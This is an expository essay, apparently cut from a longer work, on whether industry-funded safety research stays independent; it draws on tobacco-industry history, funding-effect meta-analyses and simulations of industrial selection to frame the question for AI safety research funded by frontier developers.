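# Funding independence of safety researchers as a test of industry research pledges

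## What a research pledge is and why its funding is tested

A research pledge is a public promise by a company or an industry to pay for research into the hazards of its own product. In the best-known example, American cigarette makers promised in January 1954 to fund research into smoking and health. Other industries have made similar promises, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now pay for some of the research into whether those models are safe.

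A sponsor is anyone who pays for a study or research programme and has an interest in what it finds. It seems fair that a company that profits from a product, rather than the taxpayer, should pay for checking it, and the company often has data that nobody else has. But it also stands to lose the most if the research finds problems. A pledge is therefore only as good as the funding independence it gives researchers, meaning the degree to which they can choose their questions, report what they find and keep their income whatever the sponsor thinks of the results.

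### Two readings of the same promise

Read in good faith, a research pledge means that the company does not know how dangerous its product is, wants to find out, and will act on the answer. Tobacco executives made these claims. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, promised that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any knowledge that it was selling something harmful.

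On the other reading, the pledge is a delay tactic. The hazard is already known well enough to act on, but the industry calls for more research instead of acting. Even good research can serve this purpose as long as it remains unfinished.

A call for more research is weak evidence of a company's motives, because honest scientists make such calls all the time. *Written Direct*, Allan Brandt's 2004 testimony as a historian of medicine for the US government's case against the cigarette companies, cites a 1957 report by a study group of cancer and heart experts. The group held that the evidence put smoking's role in lung cancer beyond reasonable doubt and was strong enough to start considering public health measures, but it also asked for more research to clarify many details. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill explained in 1965 why the two positions are compatible: all scientific work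 is open to revision, but that gives nobody the freedom to "postpone the action that it appears to demand". What the company does in the meantime matters more than the call itself, as does whether the research addresses the question whose answer would cost the company money.

### The Frank Statement

By the end of 1953, two large studies, one American and one British, had compared lung cancer patients with other people and linked the disease to cigarettes. That December, the American researchers also reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had given more than half of them tumours. The cigarette companies' executives turned for help to John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton.

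The executives' first idea, according to Brandt, was a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". Hill was sceptical. A campaign that merely called the harms unproven might look self-interested, so he suggested that the industry sponsor new research, and the executives adopted his alternative, a Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The research programme, in other words, began as a public relations adviser's answer to a credibility problem. (Hill may not have been the first to see the use of such a body. The sugar industry had founded its own in 1943 to fund research that supported its position, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of that industry's internal papers, records that its first scientific director moved to the tobacco committee in 1954.)

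The pledge appeared on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. Hill and Knowlton executives wrote it. Its sponsors said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and promised joint financial aid for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They said a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run the research, with advice from a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". *TIRC Announced*, a page in an online archive of industry documents, reproduces the text.

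Many people took the tobacco companies' pledge at face value, and they had reason to. *Time* reported that week that the industry had "organized to nail down the facts". A few months earlier, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had written that the situation gave the companies an unusual chance to support impartial research. He was a sincere critic who already thought the link to lung cancer amounted to proof in the everyday sense, and the companies then promised more or less what he had asked for.

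In private, however, Timothy Hartnett, president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote on 15 December 1953 that cancer research could be "only half an answer" and that the other half was public relations, which he called "basically a selling tool". He added that one of the roughest hurdles ahead would be "how to handle significantly negative research results". Any company might worry about bad results, so that line alone proves little, but it looks worse given that Hartnett became the committee's first chairman.

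### How the Council worked

The committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, lasted more than forty years. Its scientific advisory board gave it most of its credibility, and the companies advertised the board's independence. But the companies chose the members, and they appointed nobody to the original board who was known to believe that cigarettes cause disease. Two members received grants from the Council in every year they served. The administration was no more independent. Brandt testified that Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists picked the scientific director, that the executive director was a Hill and Knowlton employee with no scientific background, and that a committee of industry lawyers oversaw the whole operation with lawsuits in mind.

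*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares tobacco and technology companies' funding of universities, quotes the Council's 1986 boast that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the figures were true and that much of the work was good. Most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of the advisory board, testified in 1960 that the programme had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. He thought such studies were a waste of time, since nobody had proved smoke carcinogenic. The programme also paid for no epidemiology, the kind of study that had raised the alarm. In a 1989 survey of the Council's grantees, only one in six said their research helped in any way to understand the link between smoking and health.

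Most of those grantees believed that smoking causes serious disease. The Council could still pay competent scientists to study the basic mechanisms of cancer, let them publish, and tell the public that the question was open. It did not need to corrupt them or change their minds. The list of grants was also useful. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that jurors in a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi saw a list of every university and medical school the Council had supported.

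Besides ordinary grants, the industry funded "special projects" that its lawyers helped choose. In a ruling on 305 documents about these projects, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) repeated an earlier finding that the sponsors had selected the projects to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry". Lawyers also ran several numbered "special accounts". Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in the opinion that decided the government's case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, covered the projects and accounts under joint research directed by executives and lawyers, next to a section on "witness development". Kessler wrote that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

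Freddy Homburger, whom the Council paid to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke, said in a 1997 deposition that its representatives tried to stop him from publishing what he found. He said they told him that if he published, he "would never get a penny" from the Council again. According to FAMRI's *Brion Trial*, an archive of testimony from a tobacco lawsuit, the Council's side disputed whether the animals had clear-cut cancers at all. The threat is one man's account, given long after the event, but any sponsor who decides whether to renew a grant could make the same one.

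### What the documents and the court showed

Outsiders could see almost none of this while it was happening. The evidence comes from company files exposed by lawsuits and whistleblowers. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on such files to 1995, forty-one years after the Frank Statement.

The files show that company scientists reached conclusions the companies denied in public. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the literature in February 1953 and found that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several suspect compounds, including a highly carcinogenic one, from the smoke of Camel cigarettes and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. Rodgman noted in 1962 that much of the department's data remained unpublished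 because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch quotes from Kessler's opinion, Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, wrote that the industry had followed "a holding strategy" for two decades. The strategy was to create doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, defend the public's right to smoke, and encourage objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question. The memo is direct support, from the sponsor's side, for reading a research pledge as a way to delay.

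The US government sued the tobacco companies in September 1999 under the federal racketeering statute, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the trial opened in September 2004 and Judge Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006. An appeals court upheld part of the decision and vacated part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) describes a nine-month trial, more than 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal racketeering enterprise. But the government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

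The Council had already dissolved under a 1998 settlement, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. The court's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* also permanently barred the companies from "reconstituting the form or function" of the Council. The judge treated the research body itself, and not just the advertisements around it, as something the companies could not safely have again.

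Brandt dates the scientific consensus on smoking and lung cancer to the 1950s, while Judge Kessler dates it to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. If Kessler is right, some of the men who signed the Frank Statement could have believed it, and an industry lawyer later said that many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. What the signers believed in 1954 is still open to argument, and the organisation they built to carry out the pledge is stronger evidence against it.

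### Why look at the money

A company's intentions are hidden, and they may differ between the laboratory, the legal department and the chief executive's office. Establishing the tobacco companies' intentions took decades of litigation, and even then the files were incomplete. In 2004 the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million after finding that eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents. Anyone who has to judge a research pledge while it still matters cannot wait for such evidence.

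Outsiders can ask to see contracts, boards and budgets at the start. The Frank Statement described its new committee as "a joint industry group" made up of the companies and trade associations that had signed. Disinterested scientists would "advise the Committee on its research activities", but the companies would make the decisions. A careful reader could have seen this on the morning the statement appeared, without a subpoena. Brandt testified that many researchers had urged the industry to give its money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, because the public would believe only an independent assessment. This would have been arm's-length funding, a better arrangement in which a body the sponsor does not control decides who receives the sponsor's money. The companies turned it down and kept the programme under their own control.

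People inside the industry could apply the same test, which requires no theory of anyone's motives. In 1977 the president of American Tobacco complained that the Council had one person acting as both scientific director and near-grantee, an arrangement he called "hardly compatible with the administration of an objective and independent grant program".

Inspection can miss problems. Someone who looked quickly at the Council would have seen distinguished scientists on the letterhead and stopped there, and the special projects and Homburger's alleged threat came to light only through lawsuits. A useful test therefore has to cover who picks the board as well as who sits on it, and it has to count secrecy about the terms against the sponsor. A weak structure does not prove bad faith, since a well-meaning company can set up a programme carelessly, but it does show how much the public has to take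 on trust.

### The question for AI

Abdalla and Abdalla compare large technology companies, including OpenAI, to the tobacco industry. They argue that industry money warps research whether or not anyone intends it. They do not claim that technology companies are trying to influence academia, and they can describe the tobacco industry's intentions only because litigation exposed them. Their argument seems the right place to start, but the claim that money warps research is about results and needs its own evidence.

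The comparison is also weaker because the hazard in 1954 was a disease whose cases doctors could count. Many of the harms that worry AI safety researchers have not happened yet, and experts disagree about how likely they are, so "more research is needed" is often true. That makes it harder to tell when a company is using the phrase to stall, so the way it funds the research matters more as evidence.

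Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general AI models. The test is whether safety researchers who take their money remain as independent as those funded through the best arm's-length arrangements. The benchmark is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry.

AI safety research is work on whether AI systems behave as people intend and on how to prevent them from doing serious harm. The people who do it depend on developers in different ways. University grantees are academics who accept a developer's money for a project but draw their salaries elsewhere. Fellows are usually early in their careers and live on a stipend for some months, often hoping for a job at a developer afterward. Nonprofit evaluators are outsiders who test a developer's models or review its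 safety claims. Even if they take no fee, they may be unable to work unless the developer gives them access. Company staff have the best access but the least funding independence, because their employer pays their wages, often partly in shares, sets their agenda and can hold back their papers.

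## How much sponsorship changes published results

If industry money biases research, sponsored studies should favour the sponsor more often than other studies of the same question do. This tendency is called the funding effect. Researchers look for it by collecting many studies of one kind, grouping them by who paid, and counting the results in each group. Most of this work concerns medicine, where trial reports usually name the funder and trials are similar enough to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that hundreds of such comparisons have been published since the mid-1990s.

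### Drug and device trials

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. It includes 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results, meaning that the product worked. The 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was 1.17 to 1.37. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

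A trial's conclusions can differ from its results, because researchers interpret their own data. Six of the papers checked whether the two agreed, and agreement was less common in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

The evidence on harms is much weaker. Four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, but the interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93 and Cochrane rated the evidence very low quality. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018) describe this as no difference in a journal version with the same title. That seems too strong, since the interval is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The gap is unfortunate because a research pledge is a promise to study harms.

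Reviewers look for bias by checking a study's methods, such as whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, whether too many dropped out, and whether the paper reported all the outcomes measured. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment (1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). A careful reader who looked only at methods would therefore have rated the sponsored studies as at least equal to the rest and missed the bias. This is the best argument for checking who funded a study even when it looks well made.

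The size of the effect is less settled than its direction. An earlier review by Joel Lexchin and colleagues, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found an odds ratio of 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51) for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. This isn't directly comparable with the later risk ratio of 1.27. Odds are favourable results divided by unfavourable ones, and when the outcome is common, an odds ratio is much further from 1 than the matching risk ratio. If half of independent studies favour a product, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that 80% of sponsored ones do, while a risk ratio of 1.27 means 64%. The later figure is probably safer to use, because the 2003 estimate drew on only 30 studies.

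### Research on hazards

Drug trials mostly test whether a product works. For research into whether a product does harm, the best-known comparison is *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998). They collected 106 review articles, which summarise other people's studies, and checked whether the authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

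Reviews with industry ties were about 7 times as likely as other reviews to reach a conclusion favorable to the industry. Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion. The adjusted odds ratio was 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The exact figure is unreliable because only two industry-tied reviews reached a different conclusion, but even the lower end of the interval is far above anything in the drug literature.

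All the authors had much the same body of research to read, but they differed in what they selected from it and what they said it meant. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, found a milder version of the same pattern in medicine. It pooled nine studies covering 983 systematic reviews of drugs and 15 of devices. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest reported similar effect sizes to other reviews, but were about twice as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.96, 1.23 to 3.13).

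Tobacco is an extreme case, and it would be a mistake to apply its ratio of 7 to other industries. The tobacco companies had spent decades looking for scientists who already agreed with them, so some of those 29 reviews would probably have reached the same conclusions without the money. Mobile phones are a more typical comparison.

Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, reaction times or hormone levels. In these experiments, a finding of no effect suits the industry sponsor. They counted an experiment as finding an effect if it reported at least one statistically significant result. Four of the 12 experiments with only industry money found an effect, compared with 9 of the 11 with money from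 public agencies or charities. The odds ratio was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.78), and it changed little when Huss and colleagues adjusted for study quality and other factors one at a time.

The industry experiments also measured more outcomes, a median of 17.5 compared with 10, which should have made them more likely to report at least one significant result. At the usual 5% threshold, an experiment that runs 17 unrelated tests on a harmless device has a 58% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is somewhat lower when the outcomes are related, as they usually are within one experiment. Yet only a third of the industry experiments reported any significant result.

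Another 14 experiments had both industry and independent funding, which makes them the most relevant for judging joint funding. Ten of the 14 reported an effect, a share close to that of the public group. They were also the highest-quality experiments in the set. Eight of them kept both the volunteers and the people assessing them from knowing when the radiation was on, compared with one of the 12 industry-only experiments and 3 of the 11 public ones. This is encouraging for arrangements such as the Health Effects Institute, but 14 experiments are weak evidence. The odds ratio for mixed against public funding was 0.56, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.80, so the data are about as consistent with a large bias in the jointly funded work as with none.

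Four years later, van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010) added 75 newer experiments in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*. They read only the abstracts, so the table uses abstracts for both periods. The counts for the newer experiments are calculated from their published odds ratios and their total of 27 experiments that reported an effect.

| Who paid | Reported an effect, 1995 to early 2005 | Reported an effect, 2005 to 2009 |
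|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 9 |
| Public (earlier period includes charities) | 7 of 11 | 9 of 33 |
| Mixed | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Not reported | 15 of 20 | 11 of 19 |

Van Nierop and colleagues concluded that the update confirmed the earlier finding. Combining both periods and adjusting for publication year, they found an odds ratio of 0.20 (0.05 to 0.85) for industry funding. But the newer experiments support that conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests. Two of them used telecommunications money, with a university acting as a firewall between the researchers and the sponsor. Both reported effects, and van Nierop and colleagues put them in the mixed group. If they are counted as industry-funded instead, 3 of the 11 newer industry-funded experiments reported effects, the same 27% as the 9 of 33 publicly funded ones, and the newer work no longer shows a funding effect.

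There is a case for classifying the two experiments as van Nierop and colleagues did. A firewall is supposed to keep industry funding from influencing results any more than independent funding would, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it failed. But two experiments are too few to show that firewalls work.

The table also shows that studies in every funding group found fewer effects over time. Van Nierop and colleagues suspect that better equipment explains this, since volunteers in older experiments might have felt a phone warm up or heard it buzz. If so, some of the effects reported early on were false, and the industry-funded experiments may have been nearer the truth than the publicly funded ones. A funding effect shows that two groups disagree for reasons connected with money, but not which group is right. Huss and colleagues noted that the public agencies and charities that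 funded their comparison group might prefer researchers who already expect to find harm.

Joint funding has been studied on a larger scale in medicine, although without a comparison group of trials free of industry funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, by Siena and colleagues, examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded jointly (80%). The rate was lower with joint funding, but still high. Companies may also seek partners for the trials they are less sure of, which would produce the same gap.

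### How far to discount a sponsored result

If 50 of 100 independent studies favour a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would favour it, with a confidence interval of 58 to 69. If sponsorship causes the whole gap, it accounts for roughly 14 of those 64 favourable results, or about one in five.

How much to trust any one of the 64 favourable sponsored results depends on how the extra 14 arose. Suppose a product has an even chance of working and an independent study gets the right answer 80% of the time. A favourable independent result raises the chance that the product works from 50% to 80%. If the sponsor's involvement turns 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones, which is enough to produce 64 in 100, a favourable sponsored result raises the chance only to 67%. An unfavourable sponsored result lowers it to 20%, as an independent one would,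 because this example assumes that sponsorship never turns favourable results into unfavourable ones. A company-funded study that finds a problem therefore deserves as much weight as an independent study that finds one.

But suppose instead that companies run honest trials and pick better products to test. To get 64 favourable results in 100, about 72% of the products would have to work, and a product with a favourable result would have a 91% chance of working. Readers would then have no reason to discount the result because of its funding. The ratio of 1.27 is compatible with both explanations, so the size of the funding effect doesn't determine how sceptical to be.

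Defenders of industry research give the second explanation, and they are partly right. The best evidence comes from *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which uses the fact that different funders often test exactly the same pair of drugs. For instance, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and was the sole funder of fourteen trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

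Oostrom applied this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same rival without that sponsorship. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, on top of an average advantage of 0.35. The sponsored drug was also much more likely to appear the most effective in its trial.

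Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs, so comparisons that ignore this will mislead. Companies also choose weaker comparators. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another product of the same company, or with a different dose of itself. Choosing a weak comparator is a poor defence, because the result may be accurate but a doctor learns little from it about which company's drug to prescribe. Neither habit can explain the 49%, because Oostrom held both the drug and the comparator fixed.

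Timing explains a little of the effect. Sponsors tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug that did well in its first trials by chance will look worse in later ones, even if sponsors introduced no bias. When Oostrom controlled for the years since approval, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14. Including only trials published after approval reduced the effect by 15%.

Another possibility is that academics run worse trials, which would obscure real differences between drugs. Oostrom's comparisons among company-funded trials make this unlikely to be the main explanation. The effect was 83% when the comparison was between trials funded by different companies, and 39% when it was with trials that had no commercial sponsor. That is what one would expect if each company's funding shifts results in favour of its own drug.

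This is about as close to proving causation as observational data can get, and it is stronger than the evidence Cochrane had in 2017, when Lundh and colleagues wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. In their journal version a year later, they wrote only that sponsored studies "have" more favourable results, which is what their evidence could support.

Oostrom's study is limited to psychiatric drugs, and its result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Oostrom could also observe only some features of how each trial was run, such as dosage and length. These accounted for about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the interval ran from −38% to 45%. Most of the effect seems to come from which trials reach publication. Oostrom estimated that adding the unpublished trials would shrink it by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there are. The effect was also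 smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

It therefore seems right to heavily discount favorable results from unregistered drug trials and to trust registered trials more. Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would cut a sponsored drug's lead over the other drugs in its trial by about half, and that regulators who properly accounted for the effect would approve about 10% fewer psychiatric drugs.

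### Computing and AI

Nobody appears to have measured whether funding affects results in AI safety research. In computing more broadly, most studies of industry influence have counted ties between researchers and companies. These counts show how much research could be affected by funding, but not whether funding changes the results.

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known count, using data through 2020. They looked up the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of those whose funding they could establish, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company, and 84% had some financial tie when past jobs and graduate funding were also counted. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figures were 58% and 97%.

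These percentages get quoted a lot, and they need care. Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't establish the funding of 118 of the 267 professors. If none of the unknowns had taken company money, the 52% would fall to 29%, and the 97% for AI ethics would fall to 65%. A single internship decades ago also counts as a tie. Abdalla and Abdalla say themselves that they don't think an old fellowship necessarily damages anyone's work. (They also note, with some relish, that Google has dismissed critical research on the ground that its rival Oracle had paid for it. At least one large sponsor believes in the funding effect when the money is somebody else's.)

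Newer counts show a similar pattern. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), Bosten and Kleinberg found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, but took no position on whether this does any harm. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These citation differences measure attention and don't show that industry-funded papers are less accurate.

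In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2022, 44 of which had an author from industry. Public code makes it easier for outsiders to check the work, and 94% of the academic papers provided it, compared with 75% of the industry papers. Of all the papers, 87 used a pre-trained model, and companies build nearly all such models. The researchers state that these findings do not prove that industry has captured the field.

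*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies already shape the evidence about their own products. It gives an example from two studies involving Meta. In a study of whether Facebook improves well-being, Meta researchers accepted findings as significant at a threshold of 0.1, looser than the conventional 0.05. A later collaboration between Meta and academics tested whether the company's platforms had affected the 2020 US election, and used a strict correction for the number of tests. It found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less often, with a p-value of 0.015, which would pass either threshold. Correction raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would still have been significant at the threshold used in the well-being study.

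The example compares two papers published fourteen years apart, and standards tightened across the social sciences in that time. Correcting for many tests is also good practice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer their paper as a perspective, and its examples show that a funding effect could arise, but not how large one is.

In a follow-up, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors' recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' own rules seem to cover.

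Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers by subject. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, where the typical experiment shows users false headlines. Ties were scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal faults in the product. This pattern is consistent with the worry that companies steer attention from their designs to their users. It would also appear if companies merely funded people who already studied headlines, and the researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right. They compared only topics and leave comparing findings within a topic to future work.

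Future studies of sponsorship will have trouble finding a control group of papers without industry ties. Once Bak-Coleman and colleagues included editors' ties and an estimate for anonymous reviewers, they calculated that about 80% of the papers had some connection to industry. Public records are also incomplete. For the editors, whose CVs they could check, only 14% of the years of company funding appeared in public data. A study that relies on public records will therefore misclassify many funded papers as independent, which will tend to hide any funding effect.

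It is also harder to tell which results suit the sponsor in AI safety than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work, so researchers can code a trial as favourable or not. A finding that an AI model can deceive its users is bad news about the developer's product, but it may also make the model look powerful or the developer look candid. The comparison group has interests too, since many charities fund AI safety research because they already think AI is dangerous. Huss and colleagues had a similar suspicion about some funders of phone research.

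For now, any estimate for AI safety has to come from other fields. The drug figure of 1.27 is probably too low a starting point, because drug trials have standard outcomes, and many are registered and overseen by regulators. AI safety researchers have far more freedom to decide what to measure and what counts as a failure. The passive smoking reviews suggest how wide the gap can get when researchers have that much freedom, though the tobacco industry was unusually determined to widen it. A better estimate would require something like Oostrom's design, in which researchers with different funders test the same model on the same question, with the test and the threshold fixed in advance, and publish whatever they find.

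## How money influences honest researchers, and seven checks for it

A sponsor can shift the published evidence on a question without anyone faking data. Every study involves choices about what to ask, how to test it, what to publish and how to describe it, and honest people can make all of them in ways that suit whoever is paying.

### From the question to the next job

Coca-Cola has funded a lot of research into how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research into how asbestos causes lung cancer. The research may be good, but the sponsor's own product stands out less as studies of other causes accumulate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction".

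Researchers also have to choose a test. Twitter, now X, studied whether users' notes correcting misleading posts reduced the spread of those posts. It measured the fall in sharing only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. The result was accurate, but counting all sharing would have led to a very different conclusion. Drug companies do something similar when they test a new drug against a weak competing drug.

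A sponsor that controls data has influence even over researchers it doesn't pay. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had published several papers before it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had nothing to check the data against. In the joint study of the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, which the study's independent observer called "independence by permission". Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period and didn't disclose them until later. AI researchers usually study a company's model. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96%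 in 2021.

Money can also affect what researchers publish. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but it was falling on other platforms at the time too. Facebook has presumably tried many remedies, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company about one that failed. In psychiatric drug trials, most of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured seems to come from selective publication. Authors can also frame the same findings in different ways. Some industry researchers attribute part of social media's harm to users' negative beliefs about it, which makes the users look like the problem.

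The remaining routes depend on money the researcher doesn't have yet. Freddy Homburger said the tobacco industry's Council openly threatened to end his funding, but a sponsor rarely needs to say anything, because researchers can see whose grants get renewed and which consultants get hired again. The prospect of a job works the same way and is harder to detect, since a researcher may soften a paper in the hope of a job that never comes.

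### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also shift a field by choosing whom to fund, even if the money changes nobody's behaviour. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection. Its main example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s many cardiologists hoped that suppressing them would save lives. They disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, funded by drug companies, counted irregular heartbeats, which a drug could reduce within days or weeks. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who stayed with the industry-friendly method kept their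 funding, published prolifically and became influential. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using it.

In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had favoured the same methods before he worked with industry, so he could truthfully say that the money hadn't changed his views. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

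A sceptic might still suspect that the money had swayed these people unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation, adapted from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. It works as follows:

1. In each round, researchers run trials of whichever option they think is better. They start with between 50 and 100 trials a round. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
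2. Researchers measure success differently. Researcher *i* sees the drug succeed at a rate *p*ᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.45 with variance σ². Rates for no treatment vary in the same way around 0.50. A larger σ² means more varied methods.
3. The sponsor funds researcher *i* if *p*ᵢ > 0.45 + *T*. With *T* set at 0.03, it funds anyone whose method shows the drug succeeding more than 48% of the time. Funding adds *F* trials a round, and the simulations compare values of 0, 20 and 100.
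4. In each round there is a 2% chance that a randomly chosen researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any given one is proportional to the number of trials that person runs.

The more the sponsor spent, the less likely the community was to settle on the better option, and even small amounts made a clear difference. The sponsor had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it had nobody to favour. Varied methods made the community less reliable even without a sponsor, so the money worsened an existing weakness.

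A made-up example, simpler than the simulation, shows why this happens. Suppose ten researchers each run 80 trials of a drug, and everyone agrees that half of untreated patients recover. Eight researchers use a strict measure, which shows 42.5% of patients recovering on the drug. Two use a lenient one, which shows 55%. The pooled figure is 45%, so the field correctly concludes that the drug is worse than no treatment.

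A company now pays the two lenient researchers to run 100 extra trials each, and the pooled figure rises to 47%. The pair's share of all trials rises from 20% to 36%, so about 36% of newcomers will learn the lenient measure. Once five of the ten researchers use it, all with company money, the pooled figure passes 51% and the drug appears to work. Without the company's money, seven researchers would have to use the lenient measure for that to happen.

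Public funding can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, it mostly rewarded researchers the industry had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored industry-funded trials when judging productivity. In the made-up example, public money for another 200 trials would raise the pooled figure to 48.3% if it all went to the two most productive researchers, but lower it to 46.7% if all ten shared it equally.

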